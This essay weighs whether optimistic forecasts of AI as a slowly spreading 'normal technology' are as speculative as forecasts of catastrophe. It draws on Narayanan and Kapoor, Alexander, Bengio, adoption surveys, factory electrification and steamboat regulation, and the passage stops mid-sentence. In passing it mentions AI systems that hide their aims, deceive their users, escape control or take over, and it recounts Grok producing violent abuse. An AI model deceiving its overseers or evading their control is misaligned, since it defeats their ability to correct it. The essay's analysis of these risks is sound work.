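# Are optimistic AI forecasts as speculative as pessimistic ones?

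## The charge of speculation and the reply to it

Researchers disagree about how badly artificial intelligence (AI) could turn out in the long run. Some think that AI systems may soon exceed human abilities, that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably do what their makers intend, and that the outcome could be as bad as human extinction. They fear misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. Others expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity and computers did. They think institutions will adapt along the way and people will keep control of AI systems by ordinary means such as monitoring, auditing and restricted access.

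Critics of the catastrophic AI forecast call it speculative, and they have a point, since it concerns machines more capable than any that exist. But someone who predicts that people will keep control of advanced AI is also predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody has built, and of institutions that have never had to deal with them. The symmetry reply is that whatever standard makes the catastrophic forecast speculative makes the optimistic one speculative too. How much this reply achieves depends on what the critics mean by "speculative" and on how much the people making it want it to prove.

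### What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by speculative

The most careful version of the charge comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, gave the normal technology view its name. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose large effects on society will take decades to arrive, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

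They consider dangers including accidents, arms races and misuse, and rate catastrophic misalignment as "(by far) the most speculative" of them. An obvious objection is that every risk is speculative because it hasn't happened yet. They anticipate this objection and answer it with a definition built from two examples.

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on its course, so the real odds (if nobody intervened) were either 0% or 100%, and the 2% reflected only how imprecisely the astronomers knew the orbit. Narayanan and Kapoor call this epistemic uncertainty, and further measurements resolved it. An analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at, say, 10% has no existing trajectory to measure. Her number mostly reflects the many ways the future could unfold. Narayanan and Kapoor call this stochastic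 uncertainty, and more observation probably won't remove it.

A risk is speculative, in their sense, if people don't know whether the true risk is zero and further observation or research could settle whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk, but nuclear war isn't one.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, like the asteroid, because the case for it depends on assumptions that may turn out to be false. They use the example of the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They doubt that anyone would ever give such a machine that much power. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before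 anyone trusted it with an important decision. They may be wrong about that, but the risk still fits the definition of speculative because research can give a better idea of who is right.

Taken by itself this is a mild charge. YR4 was a speculative risk, and astronomers quite properly went on measuring it.

### Where the numbers come from

A harsher complaint, easily confused with this one, is about the probabilities people assign to an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic to accept such a probability.

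An inductive estimate is based on past cases. A car insurer, for example, looks at the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that choosing a reference class always takes some judgement, and that it is harder in some cases than in others. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates for car accidents might shift by 20% depending on the data, which insurers can tolerate. Greece leaving the eurozone is harder, since it could count as a failed negotiation or as a state withdrawing from an international agreement. They consider extinction from AI far harder still. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is any guide to whether somebody will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

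A deductive estimate comes from a model of how something works. Sherlock Holmes, in the story of the six Napoleons, puts the chance of catching his suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out what the man is looking for and where it might be. Estimates of asteroid risk are also partly deductive. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy, so they can estimate the frequency of large impacts that nobody has seen. AI has no comparable theory. The attempts that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss rest on the assumption that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain and on a guess at how much that is, and they don't address the question of losing control.

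That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's own judgement and which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that even the best track record can't vouch for these estimates, because a habit of exaggerating remote dangers wouldn't show up in it. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never goes below 1%, even for events that are one in a million. She is the worse forecaster, but the two differ only slightly, and only on rare events, so the gap between their average scores is tiny compared with the ordinary noise. To be 95% sure of detecting it, an observer would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier score, another standard measure.

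The 2024 essay uses asteroids as an example of a well-founded probability of disaster, while the 2025 essay uses the asteroid YR4 as an example of a speculative risk. These uses are consistent, because the 2% estimate for YR4 was well founded even though nobody yet knew whether it would hit. A risk can therefore be speculative without being baseless, though catastrophic misalignment has been accused of being both.

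### Three strengths of the reply

The symmetry reply, that optimists speculate too, can mean three things. The weak form is only that both sides must meet the same standard. The middle form adds that both sides have equally good evidence. The strong form is that the burden of proof falls only on those who predict safety.

Aryeh Englander made the weak version of the argument in a comment on the 2024 essay. He accepted that the forecasts are unreliable and that really good reference classes don't exist. But he asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, the authors could confidently state that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. He added that he wasn't sure the opposite policy was right either. The authors had asked for policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked why the policies shouldn't also do some good if the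 risk is high.

Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's response to Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project, his organisation, is the forecasting group that produced *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Alexander wants decision-makers to use expert judgement, risk-benefit analysis and common sense, as they would for any other uncertain danger. He objects to the idea that anyone who is uncertain enough should act as if they were certain of safety. This objection is fair, but he is partly guessing that Narayanan and Kapoor hold that view. He concedes that they never explicitly tell policymakers to ignore speculative risks. They also recommend early warning systems and more research on risks.

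Alexander doesn't hold the middle form. It would be strange if he did, because his group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and people who believe that think the evidence favours them.

It is hard to find anyone on the worried side who claims that the evidence is equal. The closest statement comes from the economist Tyler Cowen, who was arguing against that side. Alexander's earlier essay *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes him as saying that existential risk from AI is "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". Cowen concluded that nobody should be very impressed by it. Alexander took his reasoning to be roughly that there are a hundred possible futures and we die in one of them, so the chance of dying is 1%. But the answer depends entirely on how one divides up the future, and dividing it into doom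 and no doom gives 50%. Equal ignorance about a list of outcomes doesn't make them equally likely, whether an optimist or a pessimist makes the argument.

Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepted the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but argued that transformative AI in the next few decades is a less extraordinary claim than people think. By transformative AI he means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he rejected the picture of a long normal period that some people now say is about to end. He said it looks more as if "we just live on this rocket ship that took off five seconds ago". Another essay in his series is titled *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. If that is right, a calm future is not the unremarkable default,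 but it doesn't follow that every wild view is equally well supported. Transformative AI also need not be catastrophic, so a lower bar for predicting it doesn't settle whether catastrophe is likely.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, comes closest to the strong form. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published in July 2024, he asked for "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about" and complained that many of the reassuring arguments he had heard were just the intuitions of people who felt certain. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody has quantitative models of these risks and that subjective estimates can't be the only basis for policy. But he thinks such estimates are an important signal, and he cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level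 harm.

Bengio's demand is limited in two ways. First, he bases it on the stakes and on a basic case for danger that he finds compelling, rather than on symmetry, so a reader who finds that case weak has less reason to accept the burden. Second, Narayanan and Kapoor don't conclude that there is "nothing to worry about". They worry about inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, among other things.

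In a footnote to their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of evidence is asymmetric, because advocates use high risk estimates to justify policies that restrict people's freedom, and whoever wants such policies must justify the estimates. Bengio instead assigns the burden by asking what happens if the optimists are wrong. Both are reasonable considerations in deciding what to do, but neither affects how likely the catastrophe is.

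### Testing the definition

Let *p* be the true chance of an AI catastrophe. Calling the risk speculative means that *p* might be exactly zero, and that researchers could find out whether it is. Someone who holds this view can still calculate an overall probability of catastrophe by multiplying the probability that *p* is above zero by the average value of *p* if it is.

There was a 2% probability that the asteroid YR4 was on a collision course, and impact was certain if it was, so the probability of impact was also 2%. Suppose someone is 60% sure that catastrophic misalignment can't happen, and thinks the chance is one in four if it can. Her overall probability is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, which is the same number the analyst gave for nuclear war, even though only the misalignment risk is speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that she made up the 60% and the one in four. Perhaps she did,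 but then the objection is that her numbers are baseless, and calling the risk "speculative" adds nothing to that objection.

If it is unresolved whether *p* is zero, then the statement "*p* is zero" is unresolved too, so nobody can treat it as the default and make the other side do all the arguing. This follows directly from the definition, and it is enough to support the weak form of the symmetry reply.

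The middle form doesn't follow from the fact that both forecasts are unresolved. When astronomers announced a 2% chance of impact, a hit and a miss were equally unresolved, but a miss was 49 times as likely. Anyone who claims that the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts have equal support has to compare the evidence for each.

The definition is also harder to apply to AI than to the asteroid YR4, which had a fixed orbit, because what future AI systems will be like depends on decisions that people haven't made yet. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later restatement of the view, they stress that human and political choices make radically different futures possible, including the one in *AI 2027*. But they call uncertainty about such choices stochastic, which is why they don't count nuclear war as a speculative risk. The risk of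 misalignment seems to be partly speculative in their sense and partly stochastic. Research might establish whether a certain way of training AI produces systems that hide their aims, but no research today can establish whether a company will deploy such a system anyway.

The measurements of YR4 came years before the possible impact, but with AI the decisive observation might be the disaster itself. The 2024 essay acknowledges near its start that concrete evidence may come too late.

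### The nuclear war objection

Alexander also challenges the definition. He thinks nuclear war, the supposed example of a non-speculative risk, no more qualifies as non-speculative than AI does.

Part of Alexander's case is that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the third-quartile estimate for a nuclear war before 2050 is 40%, two and a half times the first-quartile estimate of 16%. In another exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Alexander points out that no reasonable forecaster would rely only on the base rate of one nuclear conflict in the past 80 years, since that figure wouldn't change even if Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear war on live television and pressed the button.

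Alexander also challenges the distinction itself. A god with complete foreknowledge would put the risk of nuclear war at 0% or 100%, just as with the asteroid. Everyone else is missing facts that could be decisive, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AIs will behave like agents. Alexander admits AI is the harder case but calls this "more a matter of degree than a sharp qualitative difference".

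He is right that there is no objective figure for nuclear war, but it's less clear that Narayanan and Kapoor needed one. Their definition depends on whether the true risk might be zero, and hardly anyone thinks that about nuclear war. The weapons exist, and a country has used them. Even the first-quartile forecast on Metaculus is 16%. By contrast, in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the bottom-quartile estimate of AI extinction by 2100 among forecasters with strong track records was too close to zero to see on the graph. (The comparison is a little unfair, because a nuclear war needn't kill everyone.) The crude base rate for nuclear war also gives forecasters a starting point that they lack for AI takeover. One conflict in 80 years implies about a 27% chance over the 25 years to 2050, which is between the two Metaculus quartiles.

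So there is a difference, but it is one of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less said so themselves in 2024, when they wrote that the lack of a reference class for AI risk was "a matter of degree, not kind". It is hard to see how a difference of degree justifies a separate category of "speculative" forecasts.

### The charge of selectivity

The most damaging charge against Narayanan and Kapoor is that they apply their own standards selectively. In *AI as Normal Technology* they write that AI risk has no useful reference class, yet they expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy because electricity, computers and the internet did. That is an inductive estimate from a reference class of three. They need to explain why AI is similar enough to past technologies to support an optimistic forecast but not a pessimistic one.

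Alexander complained about this sort of exchange in his essay on Cowen, and reports that users of the forum LessWrong call it "reference class tennis". Each side cites its favourite set of past cases, and nothing settles the dispute, because preferring one base rate to another itself requires an argument.

The 2024 essay also treats possible errors in the forecasts unequally. It devotes several paragraphs to why forecasters might overestimate the risk from AI: worried people are drawn to the field, then surround themselves with other worried people. The reasons why forecasters might *underestimate* it get a footnote, which calls them less persuasive and out of scope. The essay justifies this by the asymmetric burden, which might be a good reason to make advocates of restrictions explain their reasoning. But looking for errors in only one direction is a bad way to find out how large the risk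 is.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's defence works. Diffusion, the spread of technologies through use, has precedents, because societies have adopted general-purpose technologies before and historians have measured how long it took. There is no precedent for either losing or keeping control of a superintelligence. One can therefore consistently hold that history is informative about diffusion but not about control of a superintelligence. Whether electricity is the right precedent for AI is a further question, but there is at least evidence on both sides of it.

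Narayanan and Kapoor also claim less than their critics sometimes suppose. They say that they can't be certain and that they are describing what they view as the median outcome. Someone could agree that gradual change under human control is the median and still put 10% on catastrophe. Describing a median protects the forecast from the charge of overconfidence, but a median gives almost no information about the tail, which was the subject of the argument. The problem is more serious because they say in the later guide that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong.

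Narayanan and Kapoor put no probabilities on their own forecast, so they avoid issuing the kind of number they criticise. Alexander finds this frustrating, and says he couldn't get them to commit to a timeline. They answer that dated scenarios only make sense within his worldview, and that their own thesis, that AI's effects depend on a long chain of steps between invention and use, is "a very weak claim". But they also draw confident conclusions from it. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that drastic interventions against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. To act on that argument, a government would still have to judge how likely AI is to be normal, and that judgement is harder to check without a stated probability.

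The defence is weakest on the control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that a reader could accept one without the other. The economic argument draws on the decades that factories took to install electric motors. The safety argument is that people can control advanced AI by external limits, without first giving it the right aims, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The history of electric motors is no evidence for the safety argument, because motors can't deceive the people who use them.

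## The forecast that AI will spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change depends on the steps between inventing a technology and using it, and on how long each step takes.

### From method to organisation

In "AI as Normal Technology," an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the development and spread of AI into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product. Diffusion, the wider spread of use, can require new company structures, new habits and new laws. They think there are limits on how fast each stage can go.

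Narayanan and Kapoor claim least about the invention of new AI methods, and they say their forecast would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. Invention is limited by computing power and its cost, and by AI researchers' history of crowding around popular ideas. For decades, researchers neglected neural networks, which now underlie nearly all advanced systems.

The gap between what an AI system can do and what it can do reliably limits product development. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through experience, since better cars can drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But this took over two decades, because developers can't let cars learn by crashing. Other products need knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how a particular office works in practice,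 so developers may have to start again in each industry or even each firm. Where nobody has the knowledge yet, an AI system would have to run experiments on people, as drug companies do, and societies restrict such experiments.

Early use is slow because people take time to change their habits and learn what can go wrong, even though a company can release a free product to the whole world in a day. Organisations take longer than individuals because a firm may have to change its hiring, training and division of labour before the product makes much difference.

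### The dynamo

The best-known precedent is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In 1899, according to the economic historian Paul David, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. David (1990) estimated that both shares took about two more decades to reach 50%. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, put the factory share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

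In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories moved from this arrangement to a separate electric motor for each machine between 1880 and 1930. Many owners spent years at an intermediate stage, using an electric motor to turn a shaft that drove a group of machines. They often added the motors to the equipment they already had.

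The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings. Owners could arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them, and workers could change one department without shutting down the whole plant.

David and Wright attribute the delay largely to the cost of replacing old factories that still worked. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until the 1910s, when large power stations took over from small generators in individual plants. For about three decades before the change came, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major groups of industries.

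The precedent for slow diffusion ends with fairly fast productivity growth in the 1920s. Someone looking only at the productivity statistics in 1915 would have had little warning of that growth.

The timing also depended partly on luck. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s hourly industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. Employers therefore had a strong reason to reorganise just as electricity made it possible. David and Wright think the surge came from both developments together, so the forty years from Edison's power station to the boom depended on when wages rose as well as on the technology.

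*Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, found that manufacturers who electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those who didn't. This further complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which factory owners didn't find electrification much more efficient until they redesigned their factories. The study linked the delays to power transmission and financial markets.

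The forecast's first step, extrapolating from earlier technologies to AI, is justified only to the extent that AI shares the causes that delayed them. AI doesn't need a new network of wires to every customer, because most customers already have the internet, and firms can try it without demolishing working factories. But firms may well have to reorganise before they gain much from AI, as they did with electric motors. If reorganisation accounts for most of the forty years, AI should spread slowly too. If the delay came mostly from power lines, credit and old factories, AI could spread much faster and still be consistent with the precedent.

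### Courts, hospitals and chatbots

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow diffusion because people are careful where mistakes could do serious harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 applications in which organisations use predictions about people to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a child is at risk of abuse. They found that most of these tools use regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a fairly small set of hand-picked variables. Complex machine learning was rare, and they found no use of the methods behind modern chatbots.

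Narayanan and Kapoor say this is because it's hard to predict how a complex model will fail. Epic, a company that sells medical records software, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the model's variables was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That is an excellent clue in old records, but it's useless for warning a doctor who hasn't noticed the sepsis yet. They conclude that safety, which regulators often enforce, already limits how fast AI spreads in such tasks and will continue to.

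The sepsis tool shows why hospitals should be slow to adopt complex models, but it is a slightly awkward example of caution because some hospitals adopted it anyway.

Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. His example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an update in July 2025, it called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

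He adds that chatbots can bypass institutions. To install a sepsis predictor, a hospital must hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its records and train its staff. A doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT can just type in the question. Alexander, who is a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

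These figures include everyone who uses AI, however little. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that access to a technology is different from intensive use of it. Alexander answers that time spent is a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff policy out of a chatbot in one session. He is right about policy decisions like that, but the economic forecast is about productivity, and an AI system that people consult for a few minutes a week probably won't raise it much.

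*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) also provides some evidence on how far workers bypass their employers. It reported the first nationally representative US survey of the use of generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images, audio or video. In August 2024, 27% of workers said that their employer encouraged them to use it. About 83% of those workers did, compared with 7% of workers without such encouragement. This implies that roughly four in five of the people who used AI at work had their employer's encouragement. Employers may sometimes have encouraged AI only after workers had started using it, and the figures are two years old. Still, they suggest that institutions matter more than Alexander allows.

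### What the adoption figures measure

Both sides quote the same survey's finding that 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Personal computers had reached only 20% three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981. But Bick and colleagues found that the difference came from use at home, where a chatbot is far cheaper than a computer. The two technologies had spread at about the same rate at work.

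They also estimated that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. If AI makes people 25% more productive at the tasks they use it for, which was the median result of five randomised studies, that would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

The researchers have continued the survey. The latest figures come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The series in the table begin around the second half of 2024.

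| US adults aged 18 to 64 | Start of series | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of working hours that AI assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of working hours that AI saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The columns can be compared with each other but not with the original paper. For August 2024, the new series gives 45% of adults where the paper gave 39.4%, and its first figure for assisted hours is above the top of the paper's range. Respondents pick from brackets, such as 15 minutes to an hour a day, so their answers fit a range of possible hours, and the series reports the midpoint of that range, according to the notes to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026). The row for time saved is especially rough because it also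 relies on respondents' own estimates of how much time they save.

The first row shows how many people have taken up AI, and Alexander can fairly call that uptake fast. The fourth row shows how much work involves AI, an amount Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly call small. It is the closest equivalent to David's figures for factories, because he measured the share of power that came from electric motors rather than the share of factories that owned one.

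By that comparison, AI's share of work is small but has grown quickly. Electric motors supplied under 5% of factory power 17 years after Edison's power station opened, while AI assisted 6.3% of working hours within four years of ChatGPT's release. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's spread, since an electric motor did all the work of driving its machine, and AI may have helped only a little during an "assisted" hour.

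The survey also supports the argument about safety. The St. Louis Fed describes AI use as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. Use is unusually low in some jobs that deal with sensitive records. Researchers predicted from the work medical secretaries do that 61% of them would use AI, but only 16.8% do.

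The Census Bureau asks instead whether a *business* has used AI in the past two weeks. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", so a firm that used AI only in its accounts department could reasonably answer no. It then asked about AI used in any business function. In October 2026, after an executive order, it replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% after that change, although nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

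Between the two changes, AI use rose fairly steadily. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, compiled from the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows a rise from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Health care and social assistance firms were slightly above average, at 27.6%, so caution about particular medical tasks hasn't kept AI out of the sector.

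These percentages count a corner shop and a car manufacturer equally. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Among the firms using AI, most used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it.

Firms have also predicted their own behaviour well. In the same study, they expected AI use to reach 22% within six months, and by July 2026 it was just under that. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) reports similar accuracy in the first half of 2025. This is modest evidence for gradual diffusion, although it's much easier to predict six months ahead than twenty years.

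Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, far above the Census figure, but that the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

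McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, focuses on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were extending their use of agents across the business, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is consistent with companies getting access to agents faster than they reorganise to use them well, but also with agents not being very profitable yet.

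Programmers adopted AI early, so software is a good place to see whether progress at one stage carries over to the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Coding activity measures how busy programmers are, but downloads are a better measure of whether anyone else benefits. Most of the extra activity didn't reach users, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

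### From today's AI to more capable AI

All of these figures describe AI that people have to fit into their work. The forecast's second extrapolation is from this AI to much more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they think the later stages will still slow its spread.

But many of these delays are in human work. Programmers have to build a product, technicians have to connect it to the firm's records, and managers have to decide who does what afterwards. A sufficiently capable AI system could do a lot of this itself. A company can hire an experienced accountant without redesigning its building. She reads the files, asks her colleagues questions and is useful within weeks, even though nobody has written down much of what she needs to know. Electrification is a reasonable guide to how quickly advanced AI will spread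 if AI is like a dynamo, but a poor one if it's more like the accountant. Alexander thinks chatbots are already somewhat like the accountant, and compares using one to a lawyer consulting a paralegal. He concedes that industrial uses face higher barriers, especially if they need robots and refitted factories.

He also rejects the self-driving car as evidence that AI will spread slowly. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so he blames the two decades that self-driving cars took on AI's inefficient use of data, and he sees no reason for that inefficiency to last. Teenagers have already spent years learning how the physical world works, but he is right that future AI need not take two decades. His argument works less well for drug testing. A system that learned more efficiently might need fewer patients, but a trial would still take five years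 to show whether a drug keeps people alive that long.

The evidence so far slightly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. AI systems became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, but the share of working hours they assisted rose by only about half. In computing jobs, according to Bick and colleagues, that share rose from 9.2% in late 2024 to 15.1% in the second quarter of 2026, and nearly all of the increase came in the last two quarters. That could be the start of faster adoption or noise.

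### Inside the AI companies

A catastrophe might not depend on shops, hospitals and law firms adopting AI quickly. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast doesn't cover armed forces, because they leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study.

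Alexander considers AI companies the most important of the three, and most of the usual obstacles to adoption are weak there. Their staff are expert users, they face little regulation, and they can use a new model as soon as it exists. He expects this to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do research even faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and that automation will probably increase gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees that there will be no such moment, but he forecasts a smooth curve that is very steep. Both forecasts are gradual in that sense, so the disagreement is about how steep the curve will be.

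Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment, not development. But a company that gives its newest model access to its computers and asks it to do research has deployed it internally.

The most detailed public figures on this kind of use come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its own software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they deserve some caution. The company has found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research.

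These numbers are more consistent than they seem. The share of code measures who writes the programs, and writing programs is only part of research. If AI did a fraction *s* of all research work instantly, and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. With *s* at 26%, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, and the real gain would be smaller because people still supervise the work. To double the speed, AI would have to do half of the work.

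The same formula shows why the absence of a doubling isn't very reassuring. Research would go ten times as fast if AI did 90% of the work, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, so both sides should expect fairly modest effects now. They disagree about whether AI can take over the last part of the work, such as choosing what to study or waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of computers. If it can't, the speed-up stops early.

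Faster research also isn't enough for an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Suppose every doubling of AI capability takes three times as much research as the previous one. If each doubling makes research only twice as fast, the next one takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down even though AI is improving itself. If each doubling makes research four times as fast, the next one takes three-quarters as long. In that case, if the first doubling took a year, all the later ones would fit into the following three years, though a physical limit would stop the process at some point.

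Surveys of businesses and workers can't distinguish between these two cases, and neither can Anthropic's figures yet. Those figures measure how much of the work AI does and how fast research goes now, but the outcome depends on how quickly new discoveries get harder to make.

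## The forecast that institutions will adapt in time

If AI spreads slowly, society has time to prepare, but that only helps if someone uses the time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to do so, much as they did with earlier dangerous industries. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute discusses the fear of an AI arms race, in which rival companies or countries deploy ever more powerful systems with too little oversight and the careful lose to the reckless. They think this is an old problem that regulators already know how to solve.

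A company that neglects safety saves money, and when something goes wrong other people bear much of the cost. Customers usually can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one, so a careful company can't easily charge more. Regulators can end the race to neglect safety by making companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. They can inspect how a company works, make it pay for damage, or force it to tell customers about the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "the race goes away" once a company has to bear these costs.

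Their examples are fire safety in the American garment industry, food and worker safety in meatpacking, mining, early aviation, and steamboats. They give only a rough date for each race and don't discuss how long regulators took to end it or how many people died first. Historians have worked out both for steamboats.

### Steamboat boilers, 1816 to 1852

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion came on 9 June 1816, aboard the *Washington* in Ohio, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. A year later a panel in Philadelphia recommended testing boilers and fitting a second safety valve, locked to prevent tampering. The state legislature ignored the panel. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other states followed, but their laws didn't apply to boats that travelled between states, as most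 did.

In 1824, after the *Aetna* exploded in New York Harbor, Congress considered a bill but did not pass it. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about 60 people. The federal government then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew some up in a quarry and showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler, whereas western steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise could.

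Another bill failed in 1832. In January 1838 the Senate passed one, but the House would not pass it. On 25 April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing at least 150 people, and by July the country had its first federal safety law for an industry.

*Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) explains why the law didn't work. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, though many judges lived far from the ports and knew little about the candidates. The U.S. Congress had barred anyone with a stake in making steam engines from the job, but boat owners paid the inspectors five dollars per inspection and could choose the most lenient one on their route. The law set no standard for a sound boiler. It allowed prosecutors to charge negligent captains and engineers with manslaughter, but in ten years they brought only 18 cases under the law and won nine. Six of the nine convicted had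 their penalties reduced or cancelled.

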